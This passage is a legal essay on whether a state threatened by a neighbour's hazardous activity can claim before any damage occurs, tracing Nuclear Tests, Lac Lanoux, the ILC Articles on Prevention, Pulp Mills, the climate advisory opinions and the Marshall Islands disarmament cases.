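Petrén, however, asked only whether the law banned a particular activity, so his finding does not show that a state must prove damage. A legal system can permit an activity and still require people to do it carefully, as almost every country does with driving. A judge who applies an existing duty of care to a new machine is not making new law. So a threatened state can accept everything Petrén wrote about a ban on atmospheric tests and still argue that the state of origin owed it proper precautions.

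Petrén also expected the law to change. Before the Second World War, he recalled, a court would have rejected any complaint by one state about how another treated its own people. By 1974 the duty to respect human rights was an obligation towards all states. He saw "a similar evolution" under way in environmental protection. His conclusion therefore described the law as it stood in 1974, and a judge who used his method now would have to examine fifty more years of practice.

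### Australia's own bombs

Gros was especially struck by Australia's past support for nuclear tests. Britain exploded its first atomic bomb in October 1952 in the Montebello Islands, off north-western Australia, and the Australian prime minister praised the test as a sign of how advanced Commonwealth science was. Britain held further tests on the mainland, at Woomera in 1953 and Maralinga in 1956. Australian forces helped, and the acting prime minister assured the public that the fall-out could not endanger health. In March 1962 the government declared that the United States must be free to test in the atmosphere if the security of the free world required it. Six years later Australia joined New Zealand and the United States in a statement against atmospheric testing that named only China and France.

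Gros concluded that Australia "has disqualified itself by its conduct". He thought that what had been good for Australia and its allies could not be unlawful for everyone else. Ignacio-Pinto made the same point about Maralinga.

Hansard's *French Nuclear Tests* (1973) records the Labour politician Tam Dalyell defending Australia's plea that scientific knowledge had improved. He told the British House of Commons that people in 1966 had believed in a threshold below which radiation did no harm, but by 1973 they knew that any level could be harmful. Gros had a good reply: the United Nations had set up its scientific committee on radiation in 1955 and Australia had set up its own in 1957, yet in 1967 the Australian committee was still reporting that the French tests were unlikely to cause a significant hazard.

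Australia could argue more convincingly that it had agreed to the British tests, and that it was complaining because it had not agreed to the French ones. That argument covers only the fall-out that landed on Australia. As Petrén noted, an atmospheric explosion spreads fall-out over the whole hemisphere, so the British and American tests also exposed countries that had not agreed to them. Australia had therefore helped to expose other countries to fall-out without their agreement, which is what it accused France of doing.

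The charge of hypocrisy against Australia is mostly fair, but it is an objection to one claimant and has no bearing on whether a state can complain before damage occurs. Dalyell dismissed this sort of "you did the same" argument as "too glib by half". Fiji, which became independent only in 1970, applied to intervene in both cases, and it could hardly be held responsible for what Australia had welcomed in the 1950s.

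### When the first accident destroys the claimant

Holding a state responsible after the fact works only if the victim survives to prove its loss and the wrongdoer can still pay. It was safe to assume this for a smelter in British Columbia, but not for a country that loses its government and most of its people in the first accident. The rule therefore gives the victim less as the accident gets worse, and provides no remedy in the worst case.

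The rule also gives the state of origin too little reason to be careful. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the threat of damages deters poorly when the person who causes the harm could not pay for all of it or might never face a lawsuit. Suppose a laboratory has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that would cost other countries $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so a precaution that removes the risk for $1 billion a year is well worth its cost. But if the host state could pay at most $100 billion, its expected liability is only $100 million a year. A host state that considers only its own liability will refuse the precaution, even if it is certain that the victims will sue and win.

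Governments should deal with such dangers by treaty, as a defender of Ignacio-Pinto could argue, and they can agree on inspections and technical limits that a court would struggle to devise. But a state can refuse to join a treaty, as France refused to join the test ban, and the states that most want to run the risk have the most reason to refuse.

### What governments still argue

Parts of the old view remain good law. A state must still show damage to obtain compensation, no general rule forbids risky activity, and a neighbour's fear does not make an activity unlawful. But Ignacio-Pinto's central claim, that a state is responsible to other states only after it has harmed them, no longer describes the law. The Articles on State Responsibility do not make damage a condition of every wrongful act, and in its 2025 opinion on climate change the ICJ accepted that a failure of prevention can be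 wrongful whether or not it causes harm.

It is hard to find a government that still defends the claim outright. High-emitting states had a strong incentive to try in the climate proceedings, but the best-known objections were more modest. The United States (2024), replying to questions from the judges, argued that any customary duty to prevent cross-border harm would leave governments "a wide margin of appreciation" in choosing their measures. It added that nobody could lay down in general and in advance what diligence required, including for the production of fossil fuels. There is an echo here of France's request for a precise rule. But the American argument is about how much care a state owes, and it allows, at least for the sake of argument, that a state might owe some care before damage occurs. (Climate change is an imperfect test of the old view, since some of the damage has already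 happened.)

The objection to judges making law has also survived in a milder form. TerraDaily reported in December 2024 that the United States and China had urged the court to stick to the existing United Nations process on climate change. That would leave states bound mainly by what they had agreed to in treaties. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *World Court Details Countries' Climate Obligations* (2025), the customary duties the court identified apply to the United States regardless of which treaties it has joined.

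## The Lac Lanoux ruling that a neighbour must be heard but has no veto

In November 1957, five arbitrators ruled for France in a dispute with Spain over Lac Lanoux, a lake in the Pyrenees. Their president was Sture Petrén, who doubted Australia's case in *Nuclear Tests* seventeen years later. Spain feared that a French hydroelectric scheme would put Spanish farmers' water under French control, and argued that France needed its agreement to go ahead. The arbitrators held that France had to consult Spain in earnest but did not need its consent. France had built most of the works but had not yet diverted any water, so the arbitrators ruled before the harm Spain feared had occurred.

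### The lake and the tunnel

Lac Lanoux and the streams that feed it lie wholly in France. The lake drains into the river Carol, which runs about 25 kilometres through France before crossing into Spain at Puigcerdà. Just before the border, the Carol feeds a canal that belongs to Puigcerdà.

According to the Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), the French electricity company planned to dam the lake and raise its capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres. Water that had flowed into the Carol, and on to the Mediterranean, would instead drop through turbines into the Ariège, which drains to the Atlantic. To make up the loss, a tunnel would carry water from the upper Ariège back into the Carol, upstream of the Puigcerdà canal.

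The company would measure the lake, usually once a week, to work out how much water it had to return. This amount was the natural inflow, calculated as the rise in the lake's volume, plus the water sent through the turbines, minus any water pumped back up. The tunnel would return that water. If the tunnel failed, valves at the lake could release water down the old course. Spain would get as much water as before, but would depend on French engineers to send it.

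France and Spain settled their border in three treaties signed at Bayonne, the last in 1866. An Additional Act of the same date dealt with shared rivers. Article 8 put water under the sovereignty of the state where it lay, subject to any agreement between the two governments. Articles 9 and 10 protected existing users and divided the surplus at low water. Under Article 11, a state planning works likely to change a river's course or volume had to notify the authorities across the border, so that people there could lodge claims and both sides could safeguard their interests.

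### What Spain argued and what it left out

The two governments asked the arbitrators whether France would breach the 1866 texts if it carried out the scheme without Spain's prior agreement. Spain said it would, for two main reasons. It argued that France could not swap water between two river basins without Spain's consent, even litre for litre. It also argued that the scheme would make the return of the water "physically dependent on human will", giving France a practical dominance the treaties did not allow. Sandonato de León (2008), in *L'affaire relatif à l'utilisation des eaux du lac Lanoux*, explains that the second argument reflected a fear that France might stop the supply if relations between the two countries soured.

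The arbitrators rejected the first argument. One litre of water is as good as another for irrigation, and they thought the unity of a river basin mattered in law only as far as it affected human needs. The flow at the border would never fall below its natural level at low water. It might rise, because France had guaranteed at least 20 million cubic metres a year.

The arbitrators then noted that Spain could have challenged that conclusion by arguing that the returned water would be polluted, or that its temperature or chemistry would injure Spanish interests. Spain "could then have claimed that her rights had been impaired", they wrote, but they found no such allegation in the file.

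Spain could also have argued that the machinery would not reliably return the water, and its written pleadings mentioned complicated controls, negligence at the sluices and a blocked tunnel. But Spain never alleged that the scheme was riskier than similar works elsewhere. The Arbitral Tribunal remarked that nobody had clearly claimed that the scheme posed "an abnormal risk" to relations between the two neighbours or to their use of the water. The arbitrators considered the technical safeguards as good as they could be. Any accident that still happened would be occasional, and both governments accepted that this would not violate Article 9.

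### The power to cut off the water

The arbitrators answered the second argument, about French control, at much greater length. Nobody alleged that France was building the works to have a weapon against Spain, and the arbitrators thought this improbable. The lake supplied only about a quarter of the Carol, by France's figures. Cutting the flow would also dry out French farms on the same river and invite "formidable reprisals" along the whole border. France had also given an assurance that it would maintain the flow, and in law "bad faith is not presumed".

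Spain had appealed to the equality of the two states under the treaties. The arbitrators replied that the treaties made France and Spain equal in law, not in physical power. Otherwise the treaties would have had to ban every military installation near the border that gave one side an advantage.

The arbitrators then considered technology in general. They said that human mastery of nature had given states instruments they could use to break their promises as easily as to serve the common good. Yet the danger of misuse had not led states to make possession of such instruments depend on permission from the countries they might threaten. The arbitrators did not mention nuclear weapons, but in 1957 they must have been aware of them. They concluded that neither the 1866 texts nor customary law prohibited a state, acting in its legitimate interests, from putting itself in a position to seriously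 injure a neighbour by breaking its commitments.

This is bad news for a state that objects only to what its neighbour could do. In the example of the laboratory near the border, the neighbour could not complain merely because the host might one day turn the virus into a weapon. (A treaty can ban the means outright, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, but then the breach is of the treaty.)

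The presumption of good faith addresses the fear that France would close the valve on purpose, but not the fear of an accident such as a jammed valve, because equipment built in good faith can still fail. The International Law Commission later drew much the same distinction in its commentary on the Articles on Prevention. Stockpiling weapons does not mean that anyone will use them in war, since that takes a further decision, but the Commission treated the possibility that the explosives might go off by themselves as a risk inherent in the activity.

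### Consultation without consent

Spain claimed that France needed its agreement. The arbitrators reasoned that if the two governments could not agree, France would lose the power to act on its own territory because of another state's "unconditional and arbitrary opposition". They called this a right of veto, and said they would accept such a restriction on sovereignty only on clear and convincing evidence.

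Spain cited treaties in which states on shared rivers had promised not to make changes without consent, decisions of the federal courts of Germany, Switzerland and the United States, and more than thirty legal writers. The arbitrators still found no custom requiring such consent. They were impressed by the history of the 1923 Geneva convention on hydraulic power. Its first draft made agreement between the affected states compulsory, but the negotiators rejected this, and the final text left each state free to build on its own territory within the limits of international law.

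Spain also argued that Article 11 required consent, because a duty to inform implied a duty to obtain agreement. The arbitrators disagreed, reasoning that a treaty requiring agreement would have had no reason to mention notice, since France would have to tell Spain about the works before Spain could agree to them.

Of Spain's documents, the most awkward for France was a 1920 letter in which the French foreign ministry accepted that the diversion could be settled only with Spain's agreement. The arbitrators gave it little weight because the schemes then under discussion would have kept much of the water in France.

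Although Spain had no veto, France still had duties towards it. France had insisted that the works could not harm anyone in Spain, but the Arbitral Tribunal held that this did not excuse it from Article 11. A state that may feel the effects of a neighbour's works is "the sole judge of its interests", and it can insist on notification if the neighbour does not offer it. This matters a great deal for dangerous activities, because the state where they take place will usually have the information and will often be sure that they are safe.

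After giving notice, the state planning the works had to consider all the interests they might affect, even those that no legal right protected. It had to satisfy those interests as far as it could without giving up its own, and show that it genuinely wanted to reconcile the two. The arbitrators said a state could violate a duty to negotiate by, for example, breaking off talks without justification, delaying them abnormally, ignoring agreed procedures, or systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals. But France did not have to design the scheme jointly with Spain, and it could prefer its own plan to a Spanish one. Spain said its alternative would have produced about ten per cent less energy.

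The arbitrators judged France's good faith by how far its position had moved. In 1953 it offered only the water Spanish users actually needed, with compensation for the rest, and in 1954 it offered to return all the water. In 1955 it added the annual minimum, a joint supervisory commission and access for a Spanish official. In March 1956 it offered to time the flow to suit Spanish irrigation and to keep a reserve for very dry years. The Spanish delegation answered that any diversion was unacceptable and that discussing quantities was therefore pointless.

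The arbitrators held that a state must give its neighbour's interests a reasonable place in the plan it adopts, even if the neighbour will not compromise. This duty covers the content of the final plan as well as the conduct of negotiations. Spain's refusal therefore did not release France from the duty, but the arbitrators found that France had met it.

Spain came out of the case better than a losing party usually does. Eight months after the award, the two governments signed the *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government*, which made the main French offers binding. It fixed the annual minimum at 20 million cubic metres, required a backup outlet from the lake, set up a commission of three Spanish and three French members, and gave a Spanish consular official access to the installations at any time. If the return flow fell short, France had to correct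 it and, where necessary, pay for the damage. Either government could take a dispute to arbitration. Spain had wanted control over whether the scheme went ahead. It got the means to check that France met its commitments instead, which may be more useful for many dangerous activities.

### Does the award rule out a claim based on risk?

Lawyers can read the award as authority that feared harm gives no claim. Spain alleged grave consequences before it had lost any water, and its claim failed. The arbitrators put their statement about the mere capacity to injure in general terms and referred to customary law as well as the treaty. They also said that a state need not suspend its activities because another state disputes their legality, unless it has agreed to. It may go ahead, but it risks being found responsible later. This position closely resembles Ignacio-Pinto's "responsibility after the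 fact".

But the arbitrators did not turn Spain away for coming too early. They examined the scheme in detail before it had diverted any water, and they said that Spain could have alleged a violation if it had argued that pollution would follow. If only past damage counted, neither step would make sense. (It helped that France had agreed to the arbitration. Another defendant might well object that the dispute was premature.)

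On the rival reading, the award leaves room for a claim where a threatened state pleads and proves an abnormal risk. The arbitrators had little reason to remark that Spain had not pleaded such a risk if the plea could not have mattered. They also returned to the idea when discussing French control, observing that the political risk was no more abnormal than the technical one.

This reading is attractive but easily given too much weight. The arbitrators said that Spain would have had a claim if it had pleaded pollution, but about an abnormal risk they noted only that nobody had clearly alleged one. Both remarks also describe possible challenges to the finding that Spanish users would lose nothing. A high risk of failure might therefore have counted only as evidence that the water would not arrive, and not as a wrong in itself even if the water kept flowing.

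Spain's arguments still favour the second reading. Spain objected to French control and to the lack of its own consent, and barely raised the danger of an accident. An award against it on those points therefore does not show whether a properly argued case about accidents would succeed.

The award is weaker authority because it rests on a treaty. The arbitrators were asked only about the 1866 texts, and they looked at customary law mainly to help interpret them. A threatened state can therefore play down the broad statement about the capacity to injure. But the detailed duties of consultation also came from the treaty, chiefly Article 11, so a state without a similar treaty needs other authority for its right to be heard. The finding that custom did not require prior agreement is stronger authority, because Spain had argued at length that it did.

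The possible harm in Lac Lanoux was also easier to repair than a catastrophe would be. Gauges would soon have shown a shortfall in the Carol, France could have corrected it by opening a valve, and money could have made up for a poor harvest. Holding a state responsible after the fact works well enough for mistakes of that kind, but not for a catastrophe that the victim may not survive. The arbitrators took comfort from the threat of reprisals, but this too assumes that the victim will be able to retaliate.

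The arbitrators deliberately extended their ruling on capacity to military installations and dangerous technology in general, however, so the small stakes in this case are not enough to dismiss it. The small stakes are a better reason for caution about accidents, because there the arbitrators had only ordinary waterworks in mind. Overall, a modest form of the second reading is better. Under the award, a neighbour has no veto and the power to injure is not itself a breach, but whether a serious risk of accident can be a breach remains open.

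A state that relied on the remark about abnormal risk would still have to identify a normal level of risk for comparison. The arbitrators compared the French scheme with other works of the same kind. That comparison helps the neighbour of a badly built dam, but not the neighbour of an activity that is new or equally dangerous wherever it takes place.

### What later lawyers took from it

Later lawyers have mostly used the award for its middle position between requiring a neighbour's consent and ignoring its interests. The International Law Commission adopted that position in the Articles on Prevention, which give threatened states a right to engage with the state of origin over how to manage a risk, but no right to veto the activity. If consultations fail, the state of origin may proceed as long as it takes the other states' interests into account. The Commission's commentary refers to the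 award on this point.

The Commission read the award alongside the ICJ's *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment of 1969, under which talks are not meaningful if either side insists on its own position without considering any change. Spain, rather than France, failed that test in March 1956.

The Commission's commentary quotes the arbitrators as saying that consultations "must be genuine" and not "mere formalities", but those words come from the summary printed before the English translation of the award. The summary is a fair paraphrase, so this slip is minor. A more important slip was citing the award in support of a threshold of serious harm. The arbitrators said only that if a rule against seriously prejudicing a downstream state existed, it would not apply, because the French scheme would not alter the Carol's waters in Spain. They did not decide that such a rule existed.

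On one point the Commission went further than the arbitrators, who had held that a dispute does not by itself oblige a state to stop work. Under Article 11 of the Articles on Prevention, a state of origin should, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period during consultations if the threatened state asks. But a threatened state that has received no notification must give more than a vague apprehension. It must give documented reasons for believing it is in danger.

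The ICJ drew a similar distinction in *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a river on their border. It held that Uruguay had broken its treaty duties by authorising two mills before notifying Argentina and negotiating with it, but was free to build once the negotiations had ended without agreement. The court found this procedural breach even though Argentina had failed to prove that the mill then operating had harmed the river.

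## The view that states owe each other care before any accident

Most international lawyers now think that states owe each other care before any accident happens, as Uruguay owed it to Argentina, even where no treaty between them requires it. Each state is entitled to have its neighbours take care, but not to be free of risks from abroad.

### An aside about nuclear weapons

In 1996 the ICJ advised the UN General Assembly on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Some governments had argued that environmental treaties prohibited the weapons. The judges doubted that states had meant those treaties to take away their right of self-defence. But they added that international law now includes a general obligation on states to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction and control "respect the environment of ..." and of areas beyond any state's control.

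Much of this view rests on that sentence, even though it comes from an advisory opinion, which is not binding, and did not settle the question the judges were answering. The sentence is also vague, because a state could "respect" its neighbours' environment either by never damaging it or by taking reasonable care not to. The Stockholm Declaration of 1972, an earlier statement of the same principle, refers to ensuring that activities "do not cause damage", which sounds like a duty of result.

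The International Law Commission chose a standard of reasonable care when it adopted the Articles on Prevention in 2001. Its *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), which sets out the Articles with a commentary, cites the 1996 opinion as confirming the principle and then describes the duty as one of due diligence. The International Court of Justice took the same view in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), where it traced the duty of prevention back to *Corfu Channel* and held that a state must "use all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. The court wrote as if it had established this in 1996, although the 1996 sentence mentioned neither diligence nor significant damage.

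### How much care

The Articles on Prevention cover activities that international law does not prohibit but that risk significant transboundary harm through their physical consequences. The word "physical" excludes harm from, for example, a neighbour's interest rates. Under Article 3, the state of origin must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent such harm or, where full prevention is not possible, to minimise the risk of it.

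The Commission wrote that the care required is that of "a good Government", one with adequate laws and enough officials to monitor dangerous activities. The required care rises with the hazard, and the Commission expected much stricter rules and more vigorous enforcement for ultra-hazardous activities. It expected less of poor states than of rich ones, though every government owes a minimum level of vigilance. The standard also changes over time, because a state has to keep up with science and technology. Precautions that were reasonable when the virus laboratory in the earlier example opened may no longer be reasonable ten years later.

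One of the Commission's sources was the nineteenth-century arbitration over the *Alabama*, a warship built in England that the Confederacy used in the American Civil War. Britain, which was neutral, argued that due diligence meant the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The United States argued that it meant care in proportion to the magnitude of the matter. The arbitrators leaned towards the American definition and worried that Britain had overlooked a neutral's duty to amend inadequate laws. This matters for a new technology because a government cannot defend itself merely by showing that it enforced its existing safety law.

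A state is not responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen, but the Commission thought that the duty of prevention also includes a continuing duty to identify which activities are risky. Without this duty, a government could escape its obligations by never checking for risks.

### From permit to consultation

The remaining articles turn this general duty into a procedure. If the laboratory's host followed them, it would first require a permit before work started, and a new one for any major change, such as a new building for more dangerous experiments (Article 6). The rule also covers existing laboratories. If a laboratory breaks the terms of its permit, the government must act, and withdraw the permit where necessary.

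The government must base its decision on an assessment of the harm the work might do across the border (Article 7). The laboratory may carry out the assessment itself, but the Commission presumed that a public or private authority would evaluate it on the government's behalf, and that the government would accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the government must notify the neighbour and share the technical information behind the assessment. It must then wait up to six months for a reply before it decides (Article 8). It may withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security, but it must still tell the neighbour as much as it can, for example by describing the danger in general terms (Article 14). That exception could cover a lot of information in a field where the riskiest work is also the most secret.

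Either state can then ask for consultations (Article 9), in which both must seek "an equitable balance of interests". Article 10 lists what they should weigh:

- how great the risk is, and whether anyone can prevent or repair the harm;
- how much the activity benefits the host, compared with the potential harm to the neighbour;
- who is prepared to pay for prevention;
- whether the activity would still be viable with the precautions, or could take place elsewhere or by safer means;
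- what standards the neighbour applies to similar activities of its own.

The Commission gave none of these factors priority, but two of its comments would matter a great deal in a dispute over a catastrophic risk. First, it thought it generally unreasonable to demand much higher standards from the host than the neighbour observes at home, which gives Gros's complaint about Australia's own bomb tests a legal basis. Second, it wrote that precautions should not cost so much that they make the activity unviable. This is sensible for a paper mill but seems backwards for an activity that could kill millions, since the cost of making something safe is normally a reason to ask whether anyone should be doing it.

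If the talks fail, Article 9(3) lets the host go ahead, provided it takes the neighbour's interests into account. The neighbour keeps whatever rights it has under other rules. The host's duties continue for as long as the activity does, and sometimes longer, as with nuclear waste. The host must monitor the activity and exchange information about the risk (Article 12). The *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Centre for International Law, 2001) also require it to draw up emergency plans and to warn the neighbour of an emergency without delay.

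### Which of these duties bind every state

The Articles on Prevention are not a treaty. The Commission recommended that governments turn them into one, but in 2007 the General Assembly only commended them to governments' attention. A threatened state can therefore rely on an article only if it reflects customary law or a treaty between the two states contains a similar rule.

The core of Article 3 is well established, because the ICJ has repeatedly treated prevention as a customary duty of due diligence. The duty to assess risks is nearly as well established. In *Pulp Mills*, the judges found that states had accepted the practice so widely that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment where a proposed industrial activity may do significant harm across a border. Payne (2010), in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, presented this finding as the main news of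 the judgment. But the judges also found that general international law does not specify what an assessment must contain. Each state decides that for itself, taking into account the project's size, its likely effects and the need for diligence.

Notification and consultation came into custom a little later, when the ICJ held in the San Juan River cases of 2015 that due diligence requires them once an assessment has confirmed a significant risk. The finer details, such as the six-month wait, are much harder to claim as custom. Argentina tried it with Article 13, under which a state should inform the public likely to be affected, including people abroad, and ascertain their views. The judges held that neither this article nor the other instruments Argentina cited created a legal obligation to consult those people. (They added that Uruguay had in fact done so.)

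Even a state that had promised to follow the Articles in full could not necessarily be taken to court. If the two sides cannot agree within six months on how to settle a dispute, Article 19 lets either side require a fact-finding commission, whose report they must consider in good faith but do not have to follow.

### Two pulp mills on a border river

The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. A 1975 treaty between the two countries, called the Statute, set up a joint river commission and a timetable for reviewing new works. A government planning works that might affect the river must first inform the commission, which has 30 days to decide whether they could cause the other country significant damage. If so, or if the commission cannot decide, the government must notify the other country, which has 180 days to respond. If it objects, the two have another 180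 days to negotiate, and after that either can go to the ICJ. This procedure is close to the one in the Articles on Prevention, except that it is binding and allows either country to go to court.

Two companies wanted to build pulp mills near the Uruguayan town of Fray Bentos. The first, the Spanish firm ENCE, applied in July 2002. The river commission asked Uruguay for the environmental assessment that October and again in April 2003, and received a summary written for the public. It asked for more in August and September. Uruguay gave the mill its initial environmental authorisation on 9 October 2003 and sent Argentina the full assessment eighteen days later. Uruguay authorised the second mill, built by the Finnish company Botnia, in February 2005 without first sending the commission any documents. From August 2005 a joint group of experts met twelve times to try to settle the dispute. During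 those months Uruguay authorised the second mill's chimney and concrete foundations.

Argentina sued in May 2006. Uruguay replied that the companies had told the commission about their plans, that its own environmental law had been followed, and that two later agreements between the governments had replaced the treaty procedure. The International Court of Justice rejected these arguments. Information from a company could not replace information from the government, and Uruguay had put its own legislation ahead of its treaty duties. Uruguay had never supplied what it promised in the first agreement, and the second did not waive Argentina's rights. Uruguay also could not treat foundations as mere preparatory work, since negotiations would be pointless if one side could build while they went on. The judges found, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform, notify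 and negotiate.

The judges made this finding for both mills, even though ENCE had dropped its plan for the site in September 2006. That mill was never built and put nothing into the river, but Uruguay had still broken the law by authorising it before taking the required steps. These duties came from a treaty, the Statute, which the judges found "perfectly in keeping" with what international law requires on the subject, since good faith governs cooperation between states.

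Argentina argued that the procedural duties and the duty to protect the river were indivisible, so that a state that broke the first automatically broke the second. The judges accepted that both were meant to prevent harm, but held that a state must answer for each separately. Argentina therefore had to show that Uruguay had failed to protect the river itself. The duty to protect the river was also a duty of due diligence under the Statute, and the judges took it to require a state to pass rules and to exercise "a certain level of vigilance" in enforcing them on public and private operators.

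The evidence was extensive but mostly inconclusive. Argentina pointed to a bloom of algae in February 2009, malformed rotifers (microscopic animals), clams that had lost fat, and a fish with raised levels of dioxins. The judges found no clear link between the mill and any of these, and the data did not show that the mill's discharges had exceeded the prescribed limits. Argentina also argued, on precautionary grounds, that Uruguay should have to prove the mill was harmless, but the judges rejected this. They held by eleven votes to three that Uruguay had not breached its duty to protect the river. Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma dissented, largely because they thought the court should have appointed its own scientific experts.

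Argentina won only a declaration that Uruguay had broken the law. It had asked the judges to have the mill dismantled, to award compensation for losses to tourism and farming, and to make Uruguay guarantee that it would follow the procedure in future. The judges thought it inappropriate to order demolition for a purely procedural wrong, because the breaches had ended when the talks failed in February 2006 and Uruguay could build "at its own risk" from then on. They refused the guarantee because a court presumes that a state will act in good faith once it has been told that it was wrong. MercoPress' *Uruguay's and Argentina celebrate Court's ruling on pulp mill dispute* (2010) reported that by the time of the ruling the mill had been running for more than two years and produced over a million tons of pulp a year, and that both governments welcomed the result.

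### The two climate opinions

In May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion on states' duties under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, at the request of a group of small island states. It held that greenhouse gas emissions pollute the sea and that parties to the convention must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control this pollution. This is a duty of due diligence, but the tribunal called the standard stringent because the risk of serious and irreversible harm is high. It thought the standard could be even stricter where the pollution damages other states.

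The International Court of Justice gave its own climate opinion in July 2025, which the American Society of International Law counted as only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the court's history. The court also called the standard of diligence stringent, and said it depends on the obligation in question, the state of scientific knowledge, the risk of harm and the urgency. Much of the discussion concerns the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty of 2015, but the judges took the standard from their account of the customary duty, so it should apply to other dangers as well. They expected governments to be proactive, for example by passing laws, setting up a way to enforce them, and monitoring whether the system works. The duty extends to the conduct of private companies, where both courts thought diligence especially relevant because governments control private activity mainly through regulation.

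Both courts addressed climate change, a danger scientists have documented for decades, and the ICJ justified its stringent standard by the best available science on how risks grow with each increment of warming. The ICJ also noted that the date a state's duties under general international law arose might depend on when scientists understood the causes of climate change well enough, and it left that question to future cases against particular states. For a danger that is grave but poorly understood, the listed factors therefore conflict, because gravity and urgency call for more care while limited knowledge makes it harder to say what a careful government would have done.

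The ICJ also widened the class of states that can complain. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* records the court's finding that states owe their climate obligations, including the customary duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, to the international community as a whole, not only to their neighbours. Because every state shares the climate, the finding may not carry over to a laboratory that endangers only one neighbouring country. It is a much better fit for a pathogen that could spread around the world.

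In 2024 the International Law Commission returned to due diligence, adding it to its long-term programme of work as a topic in international law generally, not only in environmental law. A general text could help with dangers that environmental treaties do not cover, provided that its standard of care is more specific than "it depends on the circumstances".

### Can a state simply do the paperwork?

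A sceptic could say that these duties amount to very little, because the host writes its own assessment under its own law, sends it to the neighbour, listens for six months and then does what it had planned. The International Law Commission itself described the host's duty to consider its neighbour's interests after talks fail as a measure of "self-regulation". In *Pulp Mills*, Uruguay skipped most of the required procedural steps and still kept its mill.

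The reply is that following the procedure was only part of the duty. In *Pulp Mills* the judges found nothing in the Statute that lets a state meet its duty to protect the river by procedure alone. A government could assess, notify and consult properly and still be in breach because it never sent an inspector. Uruguay kept the mill because Argentina could not show that it was badly run or supervised. Uruguay's lawyers conceded that if the mill had not met the required standard, the court could have ordered additional protective measures.

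The climate opinions strengthen this reply. The Paris Agreement requires each government to file a plan for cutting its emissions. The ICJ held that filing a plan is not enough, and that each party must do its utmost to ensure that the plan reflects its "highest possible ambition". It rejected several governments' argument that the content of the plan was up to them. The law of the sea tribunal similarly did not consider compliance with the Paris Agreement enough to satisfy a state's obligations under the law of the sea.

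The paperwork also helps show what a government knew or should have known, which partly determines whether it was diligent. A host state that has received a neighbour's documented warning about a weak containment system can hardly claim ignorance of the weakness later, and a court will judge its precautions in light of that warning.

The reply is legally correct, but it leaves the threatened state with two difficulties. One is that someone has to judge whether the other state took adequate care, and the judges in *Pulp Mills* were reluctant to find fault where the science was disputed.

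A more serious problem arises if the host takes every known precaution and the chance of an escape that kills millions is still one in a thousand each year. The host may then have done all that the law requires. The neighbour could argue that no good government would license such work, and that the only appropriate measure is to stop it. This argument would have some support in the Commission's call for much greater care with ultra-hazardous activities, and in Article 10, under which states consider whether a safer activity could replace the hazardous one. But the Commission also wrote that a failure of prevention does not imply that the activity itself is prohibited, and the ICJ has not yet held that due diligence obliges a state to give up a lawful activity altogether.

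## The Marshall Islands' claim on behalf of all states

Every claim discussed so far came from a state that thought a danger threatened it in particular. On the fourth position, any state may enforce a duty owed to all states, or to all parties to a treaty, without proving damage or special danger to itself. This rule suits a global catastrophe, because if only a specially injured state could sue, perhaps none could. In 1973 Australia argued that France owed all states a duty not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but the ICJ never ruled on that argument. The fullest attempt to bring such a claim came in 2014, when the Marshall Islands sued over nuclear disarmament.

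### Nine applications, three cases

The Marshall Islands is a Pacific country of about 50,000 people. Alvarez-Jimenez recounts in *The International Law Gaze* that the United States exploded 67 nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958. For most of that time, the United States administered the islands as a United Nations trust territory.

On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed nine applications at the International Court of Justice, one against each state that it believed to have nuclear weapons. The court's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the judgment in the British case, explains why six of them went no further. China, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States had no general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in force, and none agreed when the Marshall Islands invited them to consent for these cases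 alone. The United States, which had tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, therefore never had to answer the claim. The court listed only the cases against the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan, which had made standing declarations accepting its jurisdiction.

(The Marshall Islands had deposited its own declaration on 24 April 2013, a year to the day before it sued. Britain's declaration excluded claims by states that had accepted jurisdiction less than twelve months earlier, which presumably explains the date.)

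### A duty to negotiate

The claim against Britain relied mainly on the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Robinson* (Robinson, 2016) described the treaty as a bargain: states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and five states could keep theirs for the time being but had to negotiate in good faith for disarmament. The duty to negotiate is in Article VI, under which each party undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament.

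In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ had called Article VI an obligation to achieve "a precise result", namely nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, by negotiating in good faith. This went further than the article's text, which reads like a duty of conduct. The judges concluded unanimously that states must both pursue such negotiations and conclude them. This duty is odd because no state can conclude a negotiation by itself.

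India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the Marshall Islands needed another legal basis for its claims against them. The Pakistan judgment (International Court of Justice, 2016) quoted the charge that Pakistan had not fulfilled its obligation under customary law to negotiate. The application against India (International Court of Justice, 2014) described Article VI as "an obligation erga omnes", meaning one that states owe to all.

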